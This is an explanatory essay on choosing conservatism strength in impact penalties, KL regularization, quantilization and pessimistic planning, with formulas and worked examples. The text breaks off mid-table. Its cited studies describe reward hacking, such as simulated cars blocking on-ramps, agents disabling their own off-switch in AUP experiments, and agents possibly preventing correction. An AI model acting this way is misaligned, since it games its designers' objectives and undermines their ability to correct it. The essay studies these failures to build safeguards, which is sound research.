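# Choosing conservatism strength across impact penalties, KL regularization, quantilization and pessimism

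## What a conservatism parameter does in four methods

Designers of AI systems usually express what they want as a number for the system to increase, such as points in a game, a rating from a learned model, or the average speed of traffic. Because the number only approximates what they want, a system that pushes it very high can do something they would never have chosen. One family of remedies keeps the number but limits how hard the system optimizes it. These methods include penalizing side effects, penalizing departures from a trusted way of behaving, choosing randomly among good-enough actions, and planning for the worst case. Each has an adjustable *conservatism parameter* that sets how far the system may go. Setting it too loosely leaves the original problem in place, while setting it very tightly can make the system useless.

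### Proxy reward and true reward

The *proxy reward* is the objective that designers give the system. The *true reward* is what they want, which they can rarely write down or measure in full. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers of large language models build the proxy from human annotations, labels from other AI systems, or programs that check answers.

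*Reward hacking* occurs when optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied it in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward was for short commutes, and the proxy was average speed. The autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic ran fast while everyone on the ramps stood still. The true reward, in thousands, fell from −2.28 under a policy modelled on human driving to −57.38. It also fell in the rest of the paper's five test environments.

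A proxy can correlate well with quality and still fail this way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs to one prompt. The baseline model produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The outputs' true quality scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes quality with a spurious feature and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the baseline model's output, the proxy's correlation with quality is about 0.88. A system that maximizes the proxy still produces the third output every time, and average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.4.

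Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this pattern extremal Goodhart, after Charles Goodhart's remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse when they are used for control. They distinguish it from a milder effect, such as when a coach picks basketball players by height and gets a team somewhat worse than the heights suggested. In the extremal case, the optimizer leaves the range where the correlation held, and weaker optimization may give no warning of this. This is a problem for anyone who sets a conservatism parameter by loosening it until trouble appears.

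Better proxies help less than one might hope. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that, over all randomized policies, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank every policy identically. In its cleaning robot example, three rooms matter equally but the proxy counts only the attic, so cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is worth more. The paper leaves open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimization, and all four methods are attempts to make it safe that way.

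Limiting optimization still requires some assumption about where the proxy goes wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the proxy may err anywhere and in any way, every strategy has a worst-case shortfall at least half as large as the worst strategy's. The proof pairs every possible true reward with a reversed one, whose errors are also reversed so that both produce the same observations. A strategy that does well under one reward therefore does badly under the other.

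There is also reason to expect an intermediate setting to work best. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarizes experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the true reward rose and then fell as a language model moved away from its starting point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause catastrophe and random behaviour is harmless, while an agent with the right limit on its capabilities produces valuable outcomes.

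### The reference policy and a running example

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *reference policy* (or base policy) is one that designers already trust, such as human demonstrations or a language model before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards the model for high scores. Designers believe that the reference policy seldom does harm, or that the proxy is accurate on average over the actions it takes, but they need not have checked any individual action.

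Suppose an assistant must choose a plan from those the reference policy would draft. One draft in a million would cause serious harm if carried out, so the *base rate* of harm, p0, is 10⁻⁶. The proxy scores the harmful plan 2, every ordinary plan 1, and doing nothing, which is always an option, 0. The designers don't know which plan is harmful, so they cannot remove it. A reviewer who reads ten thousand drafts beforehand has about a 1% chance of finding it. A plain maximizer searches the drafts and always carries out the plan that scores 2, so harm is certain. The example is harsher than most real cases because all ordinary plans tie and only the harmful one scores higher, but it makes each parameter's effect on harm easy to see.

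Two of the measures in use need a distance between policies, and the common choice is *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a policy π and a reference policy π₀ it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) ),

where the sum runs over actions a. In words: take the logarithm of how many times likelier each action has become, and average using the new probabilities. Natural logarithms give the answer in *nats*. The result is zero when the policies coincide, and infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes.

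Consider a case with two outcomes, harmful and ordinary, where the reference policy carries out the harmful plan with probability 10⁻⁶. A policy that always carries out the harmful plan is ln(1/10⁻⁶) ≈ 13.8 nats from the reference policy. A policy that does so half the time is 0.5·ln(0.5/10⁻⁶) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.999999) ≈ 6.2 nats away. A policy that does so once in a hundred times is only 0.08 nats away, even though it makes harm ten thousand times more likely, because KL divergence gives the log of that ratio a weight of only 1%. A policy can therefore make a rare event much more likely while keeping a small KL divergence from the reference policy.

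### The four objectives in one notation

Write R̂ for the proxy reward and E_π[R̂] for the average proxy reward that policy π earns.

An *impact penalty* subtracts a charge for changing the world:

maximize E_π[R̂] − λ · I(π).

I(π) measures the change against a baseline, and the *impact weight* λ sets how heavily that change is penalized, so a larger λ is more cautious. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed this form, using as the baseline a world where nobody ever switched the AI on. They described the weight only as "some scaling factor", and they capped the task reward so that no gain could outweigh an enormous impact. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact as the change in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing at that step. At λ = 0 the assistant carries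 out the harmful plan, and as λ grows without limit it does nothing. The method needs no reference policy, but it does need an impact measure that rates the harmful plan as a bigger change than an ordinary one. Otherwise, no value of λ makes the assistant prefer the ordinary plan.

*KL regularization* charges for distance from the reference policy instead:

maximize E_π[R̂] − β · KL(π‖π₀).

A larger *KL coefficient* β is more cautious. One can instead set a *KL budget* K and maximize E_π[R̂] subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ K, in which case a smaller K is more cautious. As β grows, or as K shrinks to zero, the system reverts to the reference policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the system concentrates on the highest-scoring responses the reference policy can produce. Between these extremes, the best policy weights each reference probability by exp(proxy reward/β),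 and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. In the running example, a budget of 13.8 nats is enough to make harm certain.

Published values of β are not always comparable, because some authors use β to weight the reward instead of the penalty. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), β = 0 gives the reference policy and a large β gives plain maximization, the reverse of the convention here.

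A *quantilizer* ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q by probability, and draws one of them at random. It has no penalty term. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea, and *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of that work, compares the result to a compromise between a human and a maximizer. A larger *quantile size* q is more cautious because the quantilizer draws from a larger pool of actions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that q = 1 is pure imitation and that as q approaches zero, the quantilizer picks the best-scoring action in the demonstrations. At q = 0.01, the chance that the assistant carries out the harmful plan rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, since no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. At q = 10⁻⁶, the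 harmful plan is the only action in the pool, so the assistant always carries it out.

*Pessimism* replaces the single proxy with a collection of possibilities, the *ambiguity set* U, and picks the policy whose worst case is best:

maximize over π the minimum, over all R in U, of E_π[R].

A larger set U makes the assistant more cautious. If U contains only the proxy, the assistant carries out the harmful plan. If U also contains a second candidate reward, on which that plan is worth −1,000 and ordinary plans are still worth 1, the assistant chooses an ordinary plan. If U contains a third, on which ordinary plans are worth −1, the assistant does nothing.

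The possibilities can also be models of the world. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that takes its most probable world-models, in order, until they cover a fixed share of its belief, and plans for the worst of them. That share is the *credible mass* m (β in the paper), and Cohen and Hutter call an agent with m = 0.95 "95% pessimistic". The agent considers only the most likely model when m is near zero, but almost every model when m is near one, and then almost any novel action looks terrible under some model. The agent can then hand the decision to a human mentor, so at this extreme it is closer to asking for help than to freezing. A related method that needs less computation subtracts κ units of estimated uncertainty from each estimated value, and a larger *pessimism multiplier* κ makes it more cautious.

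Pessimism and penalties can overlap. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) let the set U contain every reward function whose correlation with the proxy, over the reference policy's behaviour, equals a chosen r. The worst case over U is then the proxy reward minus a penalty that grows with divergence from the reference policy. The penalty's relative weight is √(1−r²)/r, which rises from 0.48 at r = 0.9 to 1.7 at r = 0.5 and about 10 at r = 0.1.

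At their loose ends the methods look much alike, while their strict ends differ:

| Method | More cautious | Loosest setting | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | larger λ | maximizes the proxy | does nothing |
| KL coefficient or budget | larger β, smaller K | best-scoring action the reference policy can produce | reference policy |
| Quantilizer | larger q | best-scoring action the reference policy can produce | reference policy |
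| Pessimism | larger U, m or κ | maximizes the proxy or single best estimate | inaction, or deferral to a mentor |

A designer who turns β or q all the way up still accepts the reference policy's one-in-a-million chance of harm. An impact penalty or a pessimistic planner can in principle reduce the risk further, but in the limit only by giving up the task. Giving up is safe only when doing nothing is safe, which isn't the case for a car that has to keep steering on a motorway.

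### Tuned and derived settings

A *tuned* setting is one chosen because it scored best among those tried. A *derived* setting comes from a *principled calibration*, a rule that starts from a stated tolerance for harm and from quantities the designer knows or can bound. Tuning is reasonable when the score is the true reward. When the score is the proxy, tuning favours the loosest setting, and when the harm is very rare, even a test that measures the true reward will usually miss it. Demski and Garrabrant complain that with quantilizers, performance seems to improve as the designer adjusts the parameter, while risk builds up until a failure that may be sudden.

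Laidlaw and colleagues derived a weight of σ√(1−r²) for a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, a relative of KL that penalizes rare behaviour much more heavily. σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the reference policy, and r is its correlation with the true reward. They had no comparable formula for KL, so they tried a wider range of values. For each penalty, they reported the coefficient with the best true reward, which they could measure because their tasks were simulations or used a stand-in for the true reward. In a simulation of insulin dosing, even the best KL penalty on actions scored −73.4, worse than the reference policy's −72.6.

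Whether a derived rule is worth having depends on four questions:

1. What tolerance does the designer state? It might be a maximum probability of harm, or a floor on the true reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer two reference points for such a floor: the value of the world with no agent deployed, and the typically far lower value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.
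2. What other quantities does the rule need?
3. Can the designer observe those quantities, or at least bound them, before deployment?
4. If the inputs are right, what does the rule guarantee?

For the chi-squared weight, the tolerance is that the true reward should not fall below the reference policy's. The rule needs σ and r. The designer can measure σ by running the reference policy and scoring the results, but estimating r requires true-reward judgements on a sample of that behaviour. The rule gives a lower bound on the change in true reward for any policy that does only what the reference policy might do. The estimate of r is the weak point, because a sample of ten thousand drafts will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million plan. If that plan's loss is a thousand times the ordinary spread in true reward, it contributes as much to the variance in true reward that r depends on as all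 the other plans together.

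## Setting the weight on an impact penalty

A good impact weight λ makes harmful plans unattractive while leaving useful plans worth doing. Whether such a value exists depends on how the impact measure scores both kinds of plan.

### The range of useful weights

Suppose the impact measure gives doing nothing 0, an ordinary plan 0.4 and the harmful plan 1.0. With the proxy rewards from before, the assistant compares three totals:

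- doing nothing: 0
- an ordinary plan: 1 − 0.4λ
- the harmful plan: 2 − 1.0λ

The ordinary plan beats the harmful one when λ is above 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, and it beats doing nothing when λ is below 1/0.4 = 2.5. Between 1.67 and 2.5, the assistant is both useful and safe. It carries out the harmful plan when λ is lower and does nothing when λ is higher.

Now suppose the harmful plan's measured impact is only 0.7. The ordinary plan beats the harmful one only when λ is above 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33, but at those values the ordinary plan scores worse than doing nothing. As λ rises, the assistant switches from the harmful plan straight to inaction at about 2.86. No value of λ makes it carry out the ordinary plan, even though the harmful plan still has the larger measured impact.

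The general condition follows from the same comparison. Let R̂ₒ and Iₒ be the proxy reward and impact of an ordinary plan, and R̂ₕ and Iₕ those of a harmful plan that scores higher on both. The useful weights satisfy

(R̂ₕ − R̂ₒ) / (Iₕ − Iₒ) < λ < R̂ₒ / Iₒ,

and some λ does so only if Iₕ/Iₒ is larger than R̂ₕ/R̂ₒ. In the example the harmful plan earns twice the proxy reward, so the measure must give it more than twice the impact, which means more than 0.8. If there are many harmful plans, each sets its own lower limit and λ has to exceed the highest of them.

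A hard limit on impact requires less precision from the impact measure. A limit of 0.5 on each plan blocks the harmful plan and allows the ordinary one, whether the measure gives the harmful plan 1.0 or 0.7. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that λ can act as a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of impact at which the penalized problem has the same solution as one with a limit. A designer could therefore state a limit and solve for λ. However, when the harmful plan scores 0.7, no value of λ reproduces the limit on individual plans. A limit on average impact can allow the harmful plan some of the time. If that plan scores 1.0 and the average limit is 0.5, the assistant earns most by carrying it out one time in six.

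*Low impact agency* (2023) suggests that an agent should perhaps avoid any action off the efficient frontier, meaning any action for which some alternative has both higher value and lower impact. This rule would prevent some pointless disruption, but it excludes none of the three options in the example because they are all on the frontier.

Some impact measures even penalize a safe plan more than a dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste, and another produces only harmless waste. The penalty can favour the toxic reaction because it produces less waste. The system then shuts the plant down if λ is high, and risks a toxic release at any lower value.

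### Why the weight has no natural unit

The weight is an exchange rate between proxy reward and impact, so its useful range depends on how each is scaled, even though scaling doesn't affect which plans are harmful. If a designer scores impact from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the useful range in the example moves from 1.67–2.5 to 0.0167–0.025. If the designer instead multiplies the proxy reward by ten, the range becomes 16.7–25.

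Armstrong and Levinstein write their low-impact utility as U = u − μR, where u is the capped task reward, R is the impact and μ plays the role of λ. They propose several versions of R. One describes the world by a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values for these variables. Another version takes a large set of utility functions and measures how much switching on the AI changes their expected values. Because μ multiplies a difference in probability in the first version and a difference in utility in the second, finding a suitable μ for one doesn't help in choosing it for the other.

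The first version is also sensitive to the list of variables. Suppose a designer adds the result of a coin flip that the AI cannot influence. Every combination splits into two equally likely ones, so R halves and μ must double to have the same effect. Ten such coins would divide R by 1,024. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend millions or billions of variables, because a long and varied list is harder for a powerful AI to evade, but each addition can change the right μ.

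*Relative reachability* is a measure with a fixed range. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

r − λ · d, where d = (1/|S|) · Σ max( Reach(s′, x) − Reach(s, x), 0 ).

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state such as the one that would have followed from doing nothing, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. Reach(s, x) is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from s to x. The measure d is therefore the average loss of access to other states. Breaking a vase costs the agent access to every state in which the vase is whole. (The paper writes the weight as β.)

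Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the choice of weight with two cases. An agent crossing a room can save a little time by walking through a vase, and an agent making an omelette must break eggs. The penalty should outweigh the small gain from the shortcut but not the large gain from the omelette. Because d lies between 0 and 1, λ is the penalty, in units of task reward, for losing access to everything. The designer still has to decide how large that penalty should be relative to the value of the task.

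*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to change chosen variables while leaving others alone. It divides the penalty weight for each variable by that variable's range, so a variable that runs from 0 to 100 does not outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1. Normalizing in this way still leaves the overall weight to be chosen, and it was 10 for two of the learning algorithms and 2 for the third.

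### What AUP's scaling term repairs

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) is the method that Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency*. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could go on to collect, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a in state s and then pursued that auxiliary reward alone. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the method defines

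Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

and gives the agent the reward

R̂(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. One reason is that an agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

Dividing by Scale turns the penalty into a proportion. An action that shifts the agent's abilities by 5% of their total receives a penalty of 0.05λ. Doubling every auxiliary reward does not change the penalty, because the factor of two cancels.

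Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards does change the result. In the AUP experiments these rewards lay between 0 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.996, so no Qᵢ could exceed 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Adding 1 to every auxiliary reward adds 250 to each Qᵢ. For any action that keeps the episode going, Penalty stays the same while Scale at least doubles, so the scaled penalty is at most half as large as before. Turner and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if the designer uses the penalty of a mild reference action as the scale, since the constant then cancels in the scale as well.

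The scaling term also doesn't correct for the units of the proxy reward. The same paper proves that a designer who multiplies the proxy by a constant must multiply λ by the same constant to keep the same optimal behaviour.

The formula does set an upper limit on λ. In most of the AUP test environments, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Once the episode ends, the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary reward, so every Qᵢ(s, a) is zero and Penalty equals Scale. The agent's reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ. When λ exceeds 1, this is negative and the agent never finishes its task. A designer can calculate the limit before running anything, but it depends on the goal's reward, so a reward of 10 would raise it to 10. The calculation doesn't give a lower limit, because that depends on the side effects λ must deter.

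Later AUP experiments dropped the scaling term, so their weights are not comparable with the original default of 0.67. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) used a weight of 0.01, which was much stricter than the original 0.67 relative to the reward available. The agent received a reward of 0.004 for each step it spent at the goal, in episodes of 20 steps, so it could collect at most 0.08. The penalty for losing all its auxiliary abilities could reach 0.01 × 250 = 2.5. In the original experiments, the penalty for the same loss was 0.67 and the reward for reaching the goal was 1.

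### How experimenters chose the weight

Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight by grid search. For each penalty in each of their small grid environments, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300, trained for 10,000 episodes, and kept the value with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. The performance score was hidden from the agent and measured both task success and safety, so side effects influenced the choice of weight. This is a fair way to compare impact measures at their best, but the designer must already know which side effects to look for.

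Even this search could not make up for a poor measure. In one environment, the agent must push a box out of its way, either to the right, where it can still be moved, or down into a corner, where it is stuck. One of the measures tested depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Neither push can be fully undone, so both received the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent pushed the box into the corner even at the best weight the search found.

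Turner and colleagues tested a range of values for the penalty weight λ in five grid environments, each built around one possible side effect. Their performance measure gave 1 point for finishing the task and subtracted 2 for causing the side effect, a deduction the agent could not observe. In the box environment, the agent caused side effects at low weights and failed to finish the task at weights above 1.

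Another environment tested whether the agent would disable its own off-switch. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without a model of its environment, left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. It could not complete the other tasks in that same range, so no single weight worked in every environment. The cause was the impact measure, which looked only one step ahead. In a simple case from the paper, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 under the one-step comparison and 250 if the agent compares staying on with being shut down. A version that planned nine steps ahead got the best outcome in all five environments at λ = 0.67.

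These environments have few states and one obvious side effect each. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells, and it can damage green patterns that have no effect on its reward. The impact penalty subtracted λ from the reward for every cell that differed from its starting state. Removing a red cell earns one point, so at λ = 1 disturbing one other cell cancels that gain.

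The results below give task performance first and damage to green patterns second, both as a share of the maximum. Each is an average over 100 levels played ten times. The "random" levels contain cells that keep producing new yellow patterns.

| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, static levels | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.27 / 0.13 |
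| Remove, static levels | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.53 / 0.10 |
| Build, random levels | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.03 / 0.07 | – |
| Remove, random levels | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.70 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.01 | – |

On static levels, Wainwright and Eckersley considered λ = 1 a good compromise, though it still left a lot of damage. On random levels, the same weight cut the building agent's performance by 40% and reduced damage only from 0.27 to 0.23. They concluded that no single penalty was "unambiguously optimal". Each static result comes from one trained agent, so small differences, such as the slight rise in performance from λ = 1.5 to λ = 2, mean little.

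In two cases the penalty made results worse. On the random removal levels, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increased disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to keep the board close to its starting state. In a navigation task, a weight of only 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7%, and damage to green patterns rose from 0.62 to 0.65.

A better measure of impact made the weight easier to set. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. They raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty too early can settle into doing nothing before it learns a less damaging way to do the task. The right weight therefore depends partly on how the agent learns. With higher final values, the agent became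 more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving altogether as the weight rose further.

The experimenters tuned their settings on one task and then used them on three others. On the tuning task, side effects from AUP were 28% of those from an agent with no penalty. On the other three they were about 75%, 63% and 39%, and AUP earned less reward than the unpenalized agent on only one of them. This is the best evidence here that a tuned weight can carry over to related tasks, although they tested each agent on the levels it had trained on.

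Language-model agents show a similar tradeoff. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do one another favours that can harm an absent team. Penalizing harmful favours cut the rate of harm in the risky cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. This penalty targeted the harm itself, which is possible only when the experimenters can identify it.

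### What a designer must know to derive the weight

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli come closest to a formula. They consider an agent that does not yet know the true reward and has only a probability distribution over candidates. At each step there is a fixed chance p that the designers reveal the true reward, and from then on the agent pursues it perfectly. Until then, its best policy is to maximize the average of the candidate rewards minus a penalty with weight

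p / (1 − p).

The penalty is the average loss in the agent's ability to pursue the candidates, compared with doing nothing. If the designers expect to correct the agent after 11 steps, p is 1/11 and the weight is 0.1. If they expect to correct it after 101 steps, the weight is 0.01. Reward and penalty are in the same units, so the weight needs no conversion.

*Conservative Agency* had loosely described λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the proxy might be. In this derivation, the list of candidate rewards represents that belief, and λ depends only on how soon correction is likely.

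The formula does not directly set λ for AUP. Its penalty lets gains in ability offset losses, whereas AUP penalizes both, and the paper defines a problem but does not show that AUP solves it. The formula also requires a probability for each candidate reward, which the paper acknowledges is hard to specify. Most importantly, it does not specify how much harm is tolerable. It maximizes an average, so a large enough gain under the likely candidates can outweigh a catastrophe under an unlikely one. It also assumes that the agent cannot affect when correction arrives, though the paper warns that a real agent might try to prevent correction.

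A designer can choose λ more directly by estimating the limits of the window in the running example. The upper limit depends only on the proxy reward and impact of an ordinary plan, which the designer can measure by scoring a sample of drafts. The lower limit depends on the highest proxy reward that any harmful plan could earn and the lowest impact that the measure could give it. Capping the task reward, as Armstrong and Levinstein propose, sets a maximum for that reward. If the cap is 2 and the designer can show that every harmful plan has an impact of at least 1.0, then any λ above 1.67 rules out all harmful plans.

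The second number is difficult to set because the designer has to guarantee a minimum impact score for plans that nobody has identified. In the experiments above, the researchers could check for side effects because they had built them in. Adjusting λ online from observed losses does not reveal the number either if the first loss is the catastrophe. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes effective, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single step could take it from inaction to danger. When the harmful plan scores 0.7, this happens however small the steps are. Armstrong and Levinstein add that there may be no safe range for a powerful AI, because news that it had done anything at all could affect economic policy or the future development of AI.

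## Choosing the quantile size

A quantilizer avoids the unit problem that makes λ hard to set. It uses the proxy reward only to rank actions, so multiplying that reward by ten changes nothing, and the quantile size q is a fraction between 0 and 1. Jessica Taylor proved a limit on how much more harm a quantilizer can cause than the reference policy, and a designer can use that limit to calculate q.

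### The bound and the rule

Let π₀(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a. The quantilizer's pool is the top-ranked actions with a total probability of q, and it divides each probability by q so that they add up to 1:

Q(a) = π₀(a)/q for actions in the pool, and 0 for all others.

If the last action only partly fits, it gets whatever probability is left. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Now let c(a) be the cost of action a, where costs can be zero but never negative. Then

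E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a)/q)·c(a) = E_π₀[c]/q.

As MIRI summarizes Taylor's result, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the reference policy's expected cost, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. This bound holds for every such cost function, so the designer doesn't need to know which actions are costly.

Call the reference policy's expected cost C and the highest expected cost the designer will accept T. The bound keeps the quantilizer within the tolerance if C/q ≤ T, which gives the rule

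q ≥ C/T.

If T is smaller than C, no q is large enough, because even pure imitation costs too much.

In the running example, suppose the harmful plan has a cost of 1 and every other plan has a cost of 0, so C is the base rate of 10⁻⁶. Because the harmful plan ranks highest, the chance of harm at q = 0.01 is 10⁻⁴, which exactly equals the bound. Over 10,000 decisions at this q, the chance of at least one harmful plan is about 63%, compared with 1% for the reference policy. A designer who would accept a 1% chance over 1,000 decisions can tolerate a chance of about 10⁻⁵ per decision, so q must be at least 0.1.

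A small q is worth its risk only if the reference policy produces enough good plans. All the ordinary plans in the example tie, so a quantilizer gains nothing useful by being selective. Suppose instead that one draft in 50 is an unusually good plan with a proxy reward of 1.5. At q = 0.02 the assistant almost always picks one of these, and the chance of harm is 5 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering q to 0.01 doubles the risk without producing better plans. But if the good plans were as rare as the harmful one, harmful plans would make up at least half of any pool small enough to leave out the ordinary plans.

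### When a quantilizer gives the best guarantee

Taylor also proved that, among all policies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's for every cost function, the quantilizer gets the most proxy reward.

The proof starts with a policy that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under π₀. If a cost function puts all the cost on that action, the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. Every qualifying policy must therefore keep each action's probability at or below π₀(a)/q. A quantilizer maximizes the expected score under these caps by giving the highest-scoring actions their maximum allowed probability until the total reaches 1.

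The result assumes a single decision and a designer who knows nothing about which plans are harmful. A designer who knew that every harmful plan involved a bank transfer could do better by excluding all plans that involve one.

Carey examines what happens when the proxy can err in other ways. He writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the reference policy. The best strategy then depends on how far the hidden part can go in each direction:

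- **The proxy can overrate an action by any amount but never underrates one.** A quantilizer's expected true reward is at least E_Q[R̂] − k/q, and with the right q no other strategy has a better guarantee.
- **The proxy can underrate an action by any amount but overrates it by at most c.** The best guarantee comes from either plain maximization, which earns at least the highest proxy reward minus c, or pure imitation, which earns at least the reference policy's average proxy reward minus k.
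- **The proxy can err by any amount in both directions.** Only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Quantilizing fails in the last case because large hidden benefits may offset large hidden harms. If half of the reference policy's actions have side effects worth 1,000 and the other half −1,000, the average is zero and the policy looks harmless, but a quantilizer might select only from the harmful half. MIRI lists a similar weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The rule for q handles this only if the designer counts harms without subtracting benefits. C is then 500 instead of zero, and no q meets a tolerance below 500.

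Even limited underrating weakens the guarantee. If the proxy can underrate actions by up to c, Carey's bound falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 9c at q = 0.1.

### Whether the designer can know C

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of C, the reference policy's expected cost. Human behaviour is a natural reference, but a quantilizer usually has to work from a model of it. A very accurate model might predict a person's next action with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer little to choose from. In a less accurate model, some of the variety comes from modelling errors. If 2% of the model's probability falls on actions that no human would take, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could draw only from those. C must therefore be estimated for the model's actions rather than for human actions.

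Any system that settles for good-enough results might build a maximizer to do the work. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid this if the reference policy is very unlikely to take that step. If the reference policy would do it once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do it at most once in ten million.

For harms that show up in ordinary data, a designer can set the limit from measured losses. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) starts with a safe policy, a second policy optimized for reward, and a record of the safe policy's losses. The user states the average loss they will accept. The method then looks for a cap on how many times more likely any action may become than it was under the safe policy. In a quantilizer, 1/q plays the same role.

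To estimate the loss under a given cap, the method reweights each recorded loss by how much more likely the capped policy makes that action. It starts from the safest cap, loosens it only while every cap so far meets the tolerance, and adds a correction for limited data, because picking the loosest cap that looks acceptable would favour estimates that happen to be too low. Prinster and colleagues prove that this controls the expected loss with a finite sample if losses have a known maximum.

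The rule q ≥ C/T is based on the worst case for where the losses fall, so it caps every action at T/C times its original probability. This approach measures the losses, so it can allow a looser cap. In tests on designing biological molecules, moderate risk control improved the results because the system wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible designs. The approach helps much less in the running example, because ten thousand drafts will probably include no harmful plan. The estimated loss would then be zero at every cap, and only the correction for limited data would restrain the system.

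### Repeated choices

The bound covers one decision. If the assistant makes 20 choices in a row and quantilizes each at q = 0.1, each choice can become up to 10 times more likely, so a particular sequence of 20 can become up to 10²⁰ times more likely. Quantilizing once, over complete 20-step plans, limits the factor to 10.

The larger factor does no harm if the choices are independent and the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each, because the expected total is then still at most 10 times the reference policy's. It can be dangerous when harm comes from a combination of choices.

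Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference policy does each half the time. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and later runs the record as software. No single trade can become more than twice as likely as it is under the reference policy, but a million trades can encode a malicious program that the reference policy would essentially never have produced.

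Quantilizing whole plans prevents this, but it gives up much of the benefit. Suppose that under the reference policy, each of the 20 choices earns a proxy reward spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Method | Largest factor for a 20-step sequence | Average proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
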